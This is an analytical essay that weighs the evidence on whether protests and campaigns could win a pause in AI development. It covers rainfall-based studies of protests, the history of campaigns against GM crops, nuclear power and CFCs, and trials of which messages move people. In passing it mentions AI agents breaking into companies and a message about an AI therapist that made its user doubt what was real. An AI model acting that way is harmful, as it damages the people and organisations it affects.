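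Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, used rain on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, to look for the event's effects decades later. Places with unusually bad weather that day had weaker support for the environment 10 to 20 years afterwards, mainly among people who had been at school in 1970. These places also had more carbon monoxide in the air and more babies born with congenital abnormalities. In placebo tests, rain on other days did not predict these outcomes.

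The results are still strange. For the population as a whole, the effect on attitudes is weak enough to be due to chance, and carbon monoxide was the only one of five pollutants with a clear effect. The effect on birth defects is by far the strongest, at nearly five times its standard error. But Earth Day could presumably have changed birth defects only by changing attitudes and then pollution, so one would expect the effect to be easiest to see in attitudes.

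The Women's March took place in January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. In 2021, Larreboure and González studied whether it had helped women who ran for election in 2018. Rain did not predict attendance, so they used the statistical procedure LASSO to select a combination of weather measures that did. Across 2,936 counties, each extra 1 percent of the population marching raised women's share of the vote by 12.7 points, with a standard error of 5.5 (the 12.7 is from the paper's table; its text gives 12.95). Women in both parties gained, and turnout rose too. This evidence is weaker than the Tea Party study's because having more measures to choose from makes it easier to find some that fit by chance.

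Klein Teeselink and Melios studied the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests in 3,053 counties. They estimated that each extra 1 percent of the population protesting raised the Democratic share of that year's presidential vote by 3.3 points, with a standard error of 0.6. However, six of their nine placebo periods also gave statistically significant results. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April had almost the same apparent effect as rain in the fortnight from 25 May, when the protests began. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that a wet April often goes with a wet June, so the earlier rain may only be a stand-in for the later rain. They may be right, but something else that varies with the weather could equally explain both results. The study is therefore not evidence that the protests caused the shift.

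### Pooling the results

In 2025 Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, combined these studies into overall estimates. He had given money to PauseAI US the year before, and wrote that he would prefer to find that protests work. However, he published his code and dropped the Black Lives Matter study, which favoured his side, when he noticed the failed placebo tests. He also left out the riots because he was studying non-violent protest.

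His main estimate, based on comparing places with good and bad weather, is that protests raised vote share by about 1.6 points. To allow for unpublished studies that found no effect, he added one hypothetical study with no effect for each real study, with the same precision. This reduced the estimated gain to 0.8 points.

| What Dickens pooled | Studies | Estimate (standard error) | With imaginary null results added |
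|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, in points | Tea Party, Women's March, Earth Day | 1.59 (0.48) | 0.80 (0.41) |
| The same without the Women's March | Tea Party, Earth Day | 1.14 (0.42) | 0.58 (0.36) |
| Gain in vote share for each 1 percent of the population protesting | Tea Party, Women's March | 11.95 (4.00) | 6.43 (4.01) |
| Public support for the protesters' aims, in points | Tea Party, Earth Day | 2.68 (2.32) | 0.74 (0.65) |

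Each estimate uses only two or three studies, and they measure different things. Dickens had no voting data for Earth Day, so he used support for environmental spending and averaged it with the Republican vote and the vote for women. He also had to put all the results on a common scale, without which the headline figure would have been 3.3 points rather than 1.6. He had not fixed his method in advance, and he said he had little experience with this kind of analysis and changed several choices along the way. The finding that the effect is positive seems fairly secure, but the estimate of its size is not.

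Giving every study an imaginary twin that found no effect is a useful stress test, but it doesn't estimate how many null results are really missing. It will roughly halve almost any average. Dickens's pool does omit at least one real null result, the Poor People's Campaign.

When Dickens added the riots back, the pooled gain fell from 1.6 points to 1.1, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true gain could easily have been zero. He defended separating peaceful from violent protests because other evidence also suggests that they have opposite effects. That is reasonable for a campaign that can keep its events peaceful, but the lower figure is more relevant to organisers who can't control who turns up or what other groups do in the movement's name.

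Dickens was 90 percent confident that protests work in some contexts. He later explained that he was only about 75 percent confident in the pooled result itself, and that weaker evidence accounted for the rest of his confidence. His model also gave a peaceful protest almost no chance of losing votes, but he rightly advised readers not to take this seriously. The estimate came from the spread between two studies of famous movements, which is hardly any evidence of how often an ordinary protest goes wrong.

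### Other reviews and laboratory studies

Dickens was partly checking an earlier literature review by James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. In 2022 they had strong confidence that protests can have significant short-term effects and achieve their aims in North America and Western Europe. They had medium confidence that protests can shift votes by 2 to 5 percent, shift public opinion by up to 10 percent, and change what people talk about. They had low confidence about whether protests influence policy, change policymakers' beliefs or have lasting effects.

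The review's ratings depended on how many sound studies supported a claim, with seven or more counting as strong evidence. One critic objected that even a useless method will produce some positive results if enough people study it. Özden replied that the reviewers had really gone by the proportion of studies in favour, and that four of the five on voting had found clear gains. But those five studies are weak evidence about peaceful protest. Two report only correlations, and one of those two is about the Ku Klux Klan. Wasow's rainfall analysis is about riots, and the Black Lives Matter study failed its placebo tests, which leaves only the Tea Party study. Dickens still thought the ratings fair, although he would also have accepted medium confidence instead of strong. His view rests partly on studies of Earth Day and the Women's March, which the review had not covered.

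Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a research guide for animal campaigners, reports a second review, by Social Change Lab. The group was 60 to 80 percent confident that protests can improve public opinion by 2 to 5 percent, and 40 to 60 percent confident that they can produce a small policy gain. It was also 60 to 80 percent confident that some movements are more than ten times as effective as others, which would make an average across movements a poor guide to any one of them.

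In 2025 the same group published a two-year study of climate protests in Britain, Sweden and Germany. The protests were associated with a rise of 0.19 to 0.79 percentage points in the share of people who intended to vote for parties with strong climate policies. These gains are smaller than the American ones, and an intention to vote is weaker evidence than a vote. But the comparison with AI is closer, because climate protesters, like AI activists, ask governments to restrain profitable industries now to prevent harm later.

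Results for animal campaigns are less encouraging. Animal Charity Evaluators found mixed and often negative short-term effects on opinion, and rates its confidence in the evidence as low to moderate. In one experiment in Britain and Australia, people who read about a vegan protest became more hostile to vegans and more defensive about eating meat, whether or not the protest was disruptive. Most of those readers presumably ate meat and didn't want to stop. A pause in AI development would require less of most people, at least until they depend on the next system.

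Laboratory studies like this one avoid the problem of clustering because the researcher randomly assigns what each person reads. Orazani and colleagues combined 14 experiments and two other studies in a 2021 meta-analysis and found that people who read about non-violent protests were more supportive of the cause. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in dissertations and conference papers. The gap might mean that journals prefer striking results, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the protests.

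Orazani and colleagues compared non-violent protest with violent protest. For someone deciding whether to hold a march, that choice of comparison matters more than the size of the effect. If a peaceful march wins more sympathy than a riot, that is a good reason to stay peaceful, but it doesn't show that a march does better than no protest at all. People in these experiments also gave their opinions soon after reading an article they might never have opened at home, and the researchers didn't check how they voted.

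### A march of 300

About 300 people joined the London march of February 2026. If each of them had the same effect as a Tea Party protester, the march would have produced about 3,800 votes, with a 95 percent range of 1,300 to 6,300. The Women's March produced only about 3 votes per protester, and at that rate the London march would have produced about 900. If only the half who came with PauseAI count as marching for a pause, the estimate based on the Tea Party falls to about 1,900.

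Nearly 29 million people voted in the British general election of 2024, so 3,800 votes would be about one in 7,600. Spread evenly over the country's 650 constituencies, they would come to about six in each, which would change hardly any results. But even if one march had used up PauseAI UK's entire annual budget of about £100,000, each vote would have cost about £26, which is cheap enough that a funder should be suspicious of the calculation.

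The most basic problem is that voters worried about AI would have nobody to vote for, because no major British party proposes a pause. A Tea Party supporter in 2010 could vote Republican, and a woman was standing in many of the races that Larreboure and González studied. Extra voters worried about AI would scatter their votes among the parties, and no politician could tell from the result what they wanted. For a small campaign, letters and meetings with representatives are probably a better measure of success than votes, but none of the natural experiments counted those.

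The crowds were also much larger. Tea Party rallies drew 0.16 percent of the population on average, which in London would be more than 14,000 people. Each protester in 2009 was joining between 440,000 and 810,000 others on the same day. The figure of 12.59 is for one more person in a national wave of protest, and it may be much too high for one more person at a single march. One reason is that newspapers may ignore small protests. In the week of the Tea Party rallies, local papers ran 20 to 25 percent fewer articles about the movement where it had rained, and Madestam and colleagues think this is because editors ignored rallies that were too small. But the first protests about a new subject can get more attention than their size would suggest. The Guardian and TIME have both covered AI protests that drew far fewer people than an average Tea Party rally.

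The protests studied were about taxes, civil rights and the environment, familiar subjects that hundreds of thousands of people were ready to march about. Dickens doubts that his results apply to causes further from the mainstream. Özden says there are almost no studies of small protests, although most protests are small. The rainfall method requires a big national event, so researchers have mostly studied movements that had already drawn a crowd.

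Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks organisers should give these studies little weight either way. Replying to Dickens, she said she wouldn't have taken a finding of no effect to heart, and admitted that this looked bad. She protests because she believes turning up shows a commitment that is hard to fake, which helps to build a movement even when few people come. The Tea Party results partly support her, because counties with good weather had more organisers and bigger rallies a year later. But those rallies averaged 815 people, and San Francisco's turnout since July 2026 has not grown in the same way.

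The rainfall method compares places with one another, so it can only detect effects that are stronger where the protest was bigger. If a protest changes opinion through national television, it does so in rainy and dry counties alike, and the comparison misses the change. That could hide a benefit, but it could also hide polarisation, which many critics of AI protests fear most. Even the local gains mostly went to one party. The Tea Party counted a larger Republican vote as success, but the same result could hurt a campaign for a treaty that both American parties must keep to.

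## What campaigns against earlier technologies achieved

Besides winning votes, campaigners for a pause need a government to restrain a technology that powerful companies want to sell. No natural experiment has tested whether protesters can bring that about, so the evidence must come from history. The best case is the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. It blocked new approvals for about five years and kept the crops out of most European fields for much longer, but it didn't stop farmers elsewhere from planting them.

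In 2023, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, studied the campaign against GM crops to see what AI activists could learn from it. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature and surveyed six historians. In a companion study, he spent only two to five hours on each of several other technologies, so his judgements about GM crops deserve much more trust than the rest.

### Modified crops in Europe

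Scientists first spliced foreign genes into bacteria in the early 1970s and produced the first genetically modified plant in 1982. In the 1980s, when most people had never heard of the technology, the German Greens and Britain's Green Alliance were already questioning its safety. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018), which draws on a history by Rachel Schurman and William Munro, reports that activists from different countries met at conferences and worked out a shared case against the technology.

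For years they achieved little. They persuaded the European Parliament to reject a directive on biotechnology patents in 1995, but it passed a modified version two years later. As late as the summer of 1996, a tomato paste labelled "genetically altered" was outselling its rivals in Britain.

By then the mood was starting to change. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people. GM crops began arriving in Europe the same month, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Harrison calls these trigger events, meaning shocks that suddenly make the public see a problem. BSE in particular gave people a reason to distrust officials who said food was safe, though neither BSE nor Dolly involved GM crops.

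Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. It hardly changed in Austria and Sweden, where most people already opposed GM food, or in the Netherlands, where only a minority did. Researchers disagree about the press's role. The social psychologist George Gaskell found that opposition correlated with the amount of coverage but not with its hostility. Harrison thinks tone mattered more, and notes that coverage of AI had grown greatly by 2023 without much change in attitudes.

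Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food pressured supermarkets and governments at the same time. A few large chains dominated European food retailing, competed fiercely on quality, and could easily buy unmodified ingredients. Iceland, a British chain, dropped GM ingredients from its own-brand food in March 1998, and nearly every big European chain had followed by the spring of 1999. Food manufacturers then had no use for GM ingredients, so farmers had less reason to plant GM crops, even outside the EU. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers the industry's structure a primary reason for the campaign's success.

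EU rules let any national government object to a new crop or ask for more data. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth found sympathetic governments and helped them get scientific papers that supported objections. By late 1998 there were so many objections that approvals stopped. Governments could also ban a crop the EU had already approved if they had new evidence of danger. *Divided We Stand* (Seifert, 2006) counts 13 such bans by seven countries between 1997 and 2000, although the EU's scientific committees never found the evidence convincing.

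In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further applications to approve genetically modified crops until the EU tightened its rules on labelling and tracing (National Agricultural Law Center). Most accounts call this moratorium de facto because no law imposed it, and they disagree about its dates. After the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, its panel found that a moratorium had run from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). But August 2003 was only when the panel's work began, and the EU didn't approve another crop until May 2004.

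By then the EU had adopted the strictest labelling and tracing rules in the world (Tiberghien and Papic 2006, *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*), but they did not settle the dispute. Governments could not reach the required majority for or against any new product, so the European Commission approved each one itself. From July 2004 until Seifert wrote in 2006, it approved GM crops only for import and never for planting. By 2018 European farmers were growing about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, against more than 70 million in the United States.

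This was a remarkable result for a campaign that, as far as Harrison could find, never brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets. But the world's area planted with GM crops roughly doubled during the moratorium, from 40 million hectares in 1999 to 81 million in 2004, and had reached 185 million by 2016. The movement also led some German drug companies to shift money away from biotechnology projects at home, according to *From Streets to Suites*. People who wanted to avoid eating GM food could count a European moratorium as a victory, but for people who fear extinction, a pause in one region while development doubled elsewhere would be close to a failure.

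American campaigners made many of the same arguments in the same years but achieved much less. They pushed food companies into abandoning a modified potato and a modified wheat, but they never won a moratorium. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) attributes the difference to weaker public outrage, a more centralised regulator and an industry that stayed united. Just Food, summarising work by the political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel, adds that Europeans had less confidence in their food safety authorities. This suggests that the European campaigners owed much of their success to conditions they didn't create.

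Harrison estimates that protests added 30 to 50 percentage points to the chance of the European moratorium. At first he subtracted the chance without protests from 100 percent, until a reader pointed out that the moratorium wasn't necessarily certain just because it happened. If the chance was 40 percent without protests and 80 percent with them, protests added 40 points, not the 60 that the original method would give. Harrison corrected this, but his figures for both chances are still guesses.

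### Nuclear power, the freeze and the ozone layer

Germany's Green party grew out of a movement to close the country's nuclear reactors. In government with the Social Democrats from 1998 to 2005, it secured a slow phase-out. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives, which would have earned energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. She reversed that decision within months, after the meltdown at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023.

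Fukushima is an obvious rival explanation, and Harrison attributes only 10 to 30 points to the protests. That estimate may be too low, because France saw the same disaster and kept its reactors. One difference is that Germany had a strong anti-nuclear party ready to take votes from the government in state elections. The German case therefore supports da Rui and Fournes's advice to organise before a crisis. The effect of protest is harder to judge in the United States. Protests grew and regulation became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand were already discouraging utilities from building new reactors.

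The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. It gathered several million signatures, won referendums in nine states and got a resolution through the House of Representatives. The two countries never agreed to the freeze, and the House voted to fund a new missile, the MX, within weeks of passing the resolution.

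But President Reagan's attitude changed. He had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the anti-nuclear protesters, but he later told the protesters, "I'm with you." In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose getting rid of all nuclear weapons. The superpowers signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and another on strategic weapons in 1991.

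Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in Moscow in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending, could also explain the treaties. Reagan, too, had disliked nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign. Harrison thinks the campaign added 20 to 40 percentage points to the chance of Reagan's change of direction, but only 5 to 15 to the chance of the treaties. The lower second range makes sense because American voters could threaten Reagan's majority but had no leverage over the Soviet leadership. A campaign for a treaty between the United States and China would have the same difficulty.

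Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the idea and pressed for bans, and the United States began to impose them in 1977. After scientists found a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to make large cuts in CFCs. A boycott by Friends of the Earth may have helped persuade the British aerosol industry to support regulation before governments strengthened the treaty in 1990.

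The rival explanations are particularly strong here. DuPont, a leading producer, realised that global limits would create a market for substitutes it could make. The American government also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. By one estimate, if the United States had carried out the protocol alone, it would have gained about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Harrison gives activists 5 to 25 points for the early national bans and only 1 to 10 for the stricter international rules.

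### How AI compares

| Technology | Money at stake | Military value | Scientific agreement | Visible harm | Could one country act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | Seed sales of $2.3 billion in 1999 | Almost none | Most scientists thought approved crops safe | None from the crops, though BSE had shaken trust in food | Yes, in its own fields and shops |
| Nuclear power | About €73 billion from Germany's 2010 extension | Little in Germany, though it reduced dependence on imported fuel | Most specialists thought the risk acceptable | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Yes |
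| Nuclear weapons (the freeze) | Large defence contracts | Very high | Broad agreement that nuclear war would be catastrophic, but not that a freeze was wise | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No, the demand needed both superpowers |
| CFCs | About $21 billion in American costs | Almost none | Disputed in 1974, strong by the late 1980s | The ozone hole | Yes, and the United States gained by it |
| Advanced AI | Much of the value of the world's largest companies | High, in the view of leading governments | Divided | Break-ins by AI agents, but no mass deaths | It could slow its own companies, but not its rivals |

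None of the earlier campaigns overcame all the obstacles that AI campaigners face. The three technologies that governments restricted most successfully had little military value, and a country could restrict them at home without waiting for a rival to do the same. The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest match to AI on both points, and its supporters didn't get the freeze they demanded. They helped change how President Reagan talked about nuclear weapons and perhaps how he negotiated, and a similar influence may be a more realistic hope for a campaign against AI.

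Some of Harrison's reasons for optimism have also weakened. In 2023 he thought AI companies were probably spending no more on lobbying than the biotechnology industry, which had spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future alone began with more than $100 million. Harrison valued OpenAI at around $30 billion, but by March 2026 it was worth $852 billion, as Reuters reported that September. His main reason for pessimism, which remains a serious handicap, was that no party in power supported a pause, whereas Greens sat in the German and French governments during the fight over GM crops.

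A critic of Harrison's broader study objected that AI is more like railways than like any of his examples. The critic argued that policymakers never thought genetically modified (GM) crops or CFCs were uniquely important to national competitiveness, and that no company was willing to spend tens of billions of dollars defending them. The critic thought politicians would treat AI as they treated CFCs only if scientists clearly agreed about the danger, and worried that copying the campaigns against GM crops and nuclear power would do more harm than good by teaching politicians to see AI as another useful technology that frightens the public.

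Harrison replied that companies usually spend far less on lobbying than they could afford, and that the energy companies in his other cases also had huge sums at stake. He also noted that Reagan's advisers had resisted arms control on national security grounds. Some Swedish politicians had thought nuclear weapons vital too, yet Sweden abandoned its weapons programme in 1968. He accepted that AI matters more strategically than his other cases but doubted the comparison with railways, though he admitted he didn't know how profitable or strategically important railways had been.

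The critic's argument is stronger than Harrison's. Harrison argued that electricity and the printing press were poor comparisons for AI because individual tinkerers developed them, whereas a few rich companies are building AI. But railways also needed large companies and vast amounts of capital. Sweden, meanwhile, gave up a weapon that seemed to offer little deterrence and might have drawn it into a war, and the American and Chinese governments don't see AI that way. The critic's objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause, though. Harrison accepts that a technology with great strategic advantages will almost certainly spread eventually, but thinks that even a short delay could be vital if it comes at the right time.

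### When a campaign wins and does harm

Most plant scientists think Europe was wrong about genetically modified crops, and Harrison agrees that it over-regulated them. He set aside whether the regulation was justified because he was studying whether protests work, but anyone deciding whether to fund a campaign also has to ask whether its success would be good.

CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reported American industry groups' claim that the EU's GM moratorium had cost exporters about $300 million a year since 1998. The figure came from the companies that wanted the market reopened, and it measures their loss rather than the world's. According to Tiberghien and Papic, European buyers turned to Brazil and Argentina for much of their soya and maize, so farmers there gained some of what American farmers lost.

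The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A, a lack of which blinds and kills children in poor countries. IEA's *Not Invented Here #5*, from a British free-market think tank, blames activists for tragic consequences. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing the rice. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, replied in 2016 that the rice wasn't ready, because breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary varieties. If they are right, much of the delay would have happened without any protests, and the campaign caused at most part of the estimated loss.

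The campaign may also have strengthened the companies it opposed. Savage (2013), who supports GM crops, argues that activists made approval too expensive for small firms, universities and public programmes, so only large companies can afford it. Many activists objected to modified crops because they feared corporate control of food, so for them this would be a backfire in the strict sense.

The evidence of harm is better for nuclear power. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how Germany would have produced its electricity if it had kept the reactors it closed after Fukushima. They found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost power, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. Over 70 percent of that cost came from roughly 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they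 lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

Defenders of the phase-out reply that German coal use has fallen since 2011, and that closing reactors strengthened the political case for wind and solar power. Coal use did fall, but the economists asked how much further it would have fallen with the reactors running. The second point could reduce their estimate considerably, because they assumed renewables would have grown just as much without the phase-out. The estimate also depends on the monetary value placed on a death and on the risk of a rare accident. But even a much lower figure would mean that the anti-nuclear movement increased people's exposure to soot.

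A pause in AI could likewise delay medicines that more capable systems would help discover. Whether that delay is worth accepting depends mainly on how likely extinction is, so AI campaigners need to be right about the risk, and a study of successful tactics can't show whether they are. They have more expert support than opponents of GM crops had. Harrison notes that many AI researchers are among the protesters, and suggests that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is a better precedent. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded it to warn about the bomb they had helped build.

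### Why famous cases mislead

Harrison was answering Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who asked in his book *The Coming Wave* whether people had ever said no to a technology like AI. One clear example is enough to show that they have, but a handful of successes can't show how often campaigns succeed, because people mostly remember and study the campaigns that worked.

If historians write about successful campaigns more often than failed ones, their work will overstate how often campaigns succeed. Suppose activists run 100 campaigns against new technologies and 10 succeed, and historians write about 8 of the successes and 12 of the failures. Someone who read every history would put the success rate at 40 percent, four times the true rate. Harrison's sample is even more selective, because he looked for technologies that somebody had restrained and where protests might have helped.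 *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* calls the European victory over GM food a rare achievement and attributes it to "peculiar circumstances".

Some successes are also forgotten. One reader suggested to Harrison that when a campaign wins quickly, people later assume the technology was doomed anyway. More than 30 groups lobbied Congress against the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that lost its federal funding in 1971, yet few people now cite this as a victory for protest. Harrison thinks technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than the lobbying. Forgotten wins like this would make the true success rate higher than the rate among famous cases, but campaigns that failed before anyone noticed them are probably much more common.

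Selection also distorts lessons about method. Farmers, churches and consumer groups all joined the European campaign against GM crops, but its success doesn't show that broad coalitions win unless the campaigns that failed had narrower ones. Comparing campaigns that had the same aim and different results, as the European and American ones did, is more informative. Listing campaigns as they begin and following every one to its end would be better still. Local opposition to data centres would suit this approach, since there are many similar projects and planning records show which went ahead.

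## Choosing the demand and the message

Campaigners choose what to ask for and how to explain it, though they can't choose how the AI industry is organised or when the next scandal will break. A poor demand is much harder to fix than a poor explanation. A group can reprint a leaflet in a week, but it will struggle to replace a demand once thousands of people have joined because of it.

### Pause, ban or narrower rules

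Most groups that fear extinction ask for a pause or for a treaty banning superintelligence. Some also press for narrower rules, such as independent audits of AI companies or legal liability for harm their systems cause.

| Demand | Clarity | Usefulness if won | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| International pause | A single word, though officials would need a test for "more capable than today's" | High if every leading country obeys, doubtful if only one does | Specialists can redraft the terms while the slogan stays the same |
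| Treaty banning superintelligence | Easy to say, but nobody has seen a superintelligence | High if the ban takes effect early enough | Difficult once states have agreed where the line is |
| Audits, liability and similar rules | Clear to a lawyer, dull to most people | Modest, since careful companies could still race | Easy, because a legislature can amend its own law |

Despite their different slogans, a pause in AI development and a ban on AI that outperforms humans would need similar limits. Regulators enforcing a ban would have to act before such a system existed, so they would have to forbid training that looked likely to produce one, probably by limiting computing power or measured abilities. A pause would need the same kind of limits, but they would start at today's systems, which would cost companies more and leave more room for error. A ban would let companies continue until they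 approached a line that nobody can locate. That makes a ban easier to endorse, but regulators would be more likely to enforce it too late.

Narrow rules are the easiest to win. In July 2026, Illinois almost unanimously adopted the first American requirement for annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own safety rules. But if the companies all followed their rules and still couldn't control what they built, audits would do little to prevent extinction.

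### Demands that go out of date

The best-known objection to giving a mass movement any AI demand is Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). Leicht writes on AI policy and wants more of it, but he thinks a movement would get stuck asking for the wrong thing. He argues that people join a movement for a broad idea and a specific request, and judge its progress by the request. If the leaders change the request, some members feel betrayed, and the movement quarrels or splits.

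Useful AI policy depends on details that keep changing. Leicht mentions how competitive Chinese systems are, how much of a system's ability comes from its initial training rather than later refinement, and how much computing power it uses in training rather than in answering questions. To stay useful, a movement would have to keep revising its demand, and he thinks only a small group of experts can do that.

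He gives two examples of requests that would be unworkable by 2025: a pause at the level of GPT-4, and rules triggered when developers use more than about 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of computing to train a system. Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so holding AI at that level would now mean withdrawing products that people use every day.

The computing threshold fails less obviously. It measures a system's capability only indirectly, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year. A system that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, well below a threshold designed to catch it. Developers can also train a system less and let it compute for longer when answering. A movement that had spent years winning the threshold would then be defending a rule that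 missed many of the dangerous systems.

The other difficulty Leicht raises is that nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so when they move from seat belts to speed limits, they can show members why. AI campaigners have no comparable measure, so if companies stopped releasing their most advanced systems but kept using them internally, it might look like a victory while the danger grew.

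PauseAI's leaders think a movement without a fixed demand would fall apart. Replying to critics, Fournes wrote that it needs "one clear, concrete, defensible demand" and that a precise demand also makes the movement harder to take over. He and da Rui make the same argument in their fundraising statement, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, but they call the pause an instrument rather than the final goal. Fournes thinks the constituency they are building could also support other safety policies.

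Those two claims are in some tension, because the better a single demand holds people together, the harder it should be to lead them to a different one. Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy and won. UKIP, the party most associated with the cause, did badly in the years afterwards, which suggests that the support didn't transfer. A campaign that won an effective AI treaty and then faded away would still have succeeded, so Leicht's objection matters most if the first demand turns out to be wrong.

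PauseAI's wording, "more capable than today's", is also less likely to go out of date than his examples because it contains no number. But the value of the demand still changes over time. A pause in 2023 would have held AI at roughly the level of GPT-4, whereas a pause now would leave the world with systems whose agents have already broken into another company.

The British chapter combines a fixed demand for a pause with smaller demands that its staff can change. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's name is a safeguard because it makes the pause difficult to water down, even when that would be convenient. One of the smaller campaigns was a 2025 letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it did so for Gemini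 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have helped, though Google could have had other reasons. The chapter has since proposed that the institute receive reports of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. It is also campaigning for a liability bill, which it considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon.

This arrangement answers much of Leicht's objection, since experts can revise the small requests without asking marchers to learn a new slogan. But it requires members to trust the staff's choices, and politicians who grant a small request may feel they have dealt with the matter.

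Leicht prefers separate organisations for separate constituencies. His model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress by backing laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Such groups can change course easily and are harder to divert. But if every group kept to its own issue, none would ask for a treaty.

### Which harms move people

The most direct evidence on messages comes from a preregistered randomised trial that Social Change Lab published in March 2026. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm was the most mobilising and was set at 100 on the study's index. Job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and extinction 14, the lowest score.

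By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That makes the trial more convincing than a poll, because people often say they would act and then don't. But the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign. Signing a petition during a survey is also much easier than spending a Saturday campaigning.

The scores of 100 and 14 don't show how large the difference between the messages is in practice, so campaigners who quote them may wrongly conclude that the environmental message is seven times as good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 percent of people would sign a petition without reading about any harm, 26 percent after reading about extinction, and 32 percent after reading about the environment. The gains are 1 point and 7 points. Setting the larger gain to 100 gives extinction a score of 14, although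 the environmental message wins only 6 more signatures per 100 people. If the gains were 5 points and 35, the scores would be the same, but the environmental message would win 30 more signatures per 100 people.

Small differences would also be hard to tell from chance. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects, Social Change Lab planned message experiments with eight conditions. If it divided 3,467 people equally among them, each condition would have about 430 people, and two groups' signing rates would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Social Change Lab also acknowledged that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise people outside it.

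Another limit, more important for a small movement, is that the index averages over everyone, while PauseAI depends on a few hundred people who give it a great deal of time. If the extinction message turned one person in a thousand into an organiser for five years, the index would barely change. The environmental message might win many signatures from people who never came to a meeting.

People also seem able to fear a harm greatly without seeing it as a strong reason to sign something. Transformer reported another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the British public see AI as a threat. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), which collected the views of 330 Americans, found that people feared AI getting out of control.

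Extinction may have scored so badly because people act when they think they can stop the harm. A resident can object to a data centre at a planning meeting next month, but there is no equivalent meeting about superintelligence. If that is the reason, better wording may help less than a demand that people believe somebody could grant.

### Tests of the same question elsewhere

American evidence points in a similar direction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. The abstract puts extinction last in every demographic group, but the detailed results place it fourth of six among people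 aged 18 to 24.

These scores are also relative, because participants had to choose a best and a worst message even if they found all 18 stirring or all 18 dull. Nobody signed or joined anything. The environment wasn't among the six themes, so the study can't test the British result. Clearer Thinking ran a study in the same month that included superintelligence and armed drones but left out the environment and the effects of data centres on their neighbours. Campaigners should check that two rankings cover the same harms before comparing them.

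Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, was so unpopular that it lowered the theme's average. People picked the other two as best about as often as worst. Better extinction messages might also have raised that theme's average, though probably not enough to overtake jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the weak result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with things they can relate to their own lives. A counterexample is the campaign against nuclear weapons, which frightened millions of people with the prospect of annihilation. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many viewers of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that showed a nuclear war, still remembered bombed cities.

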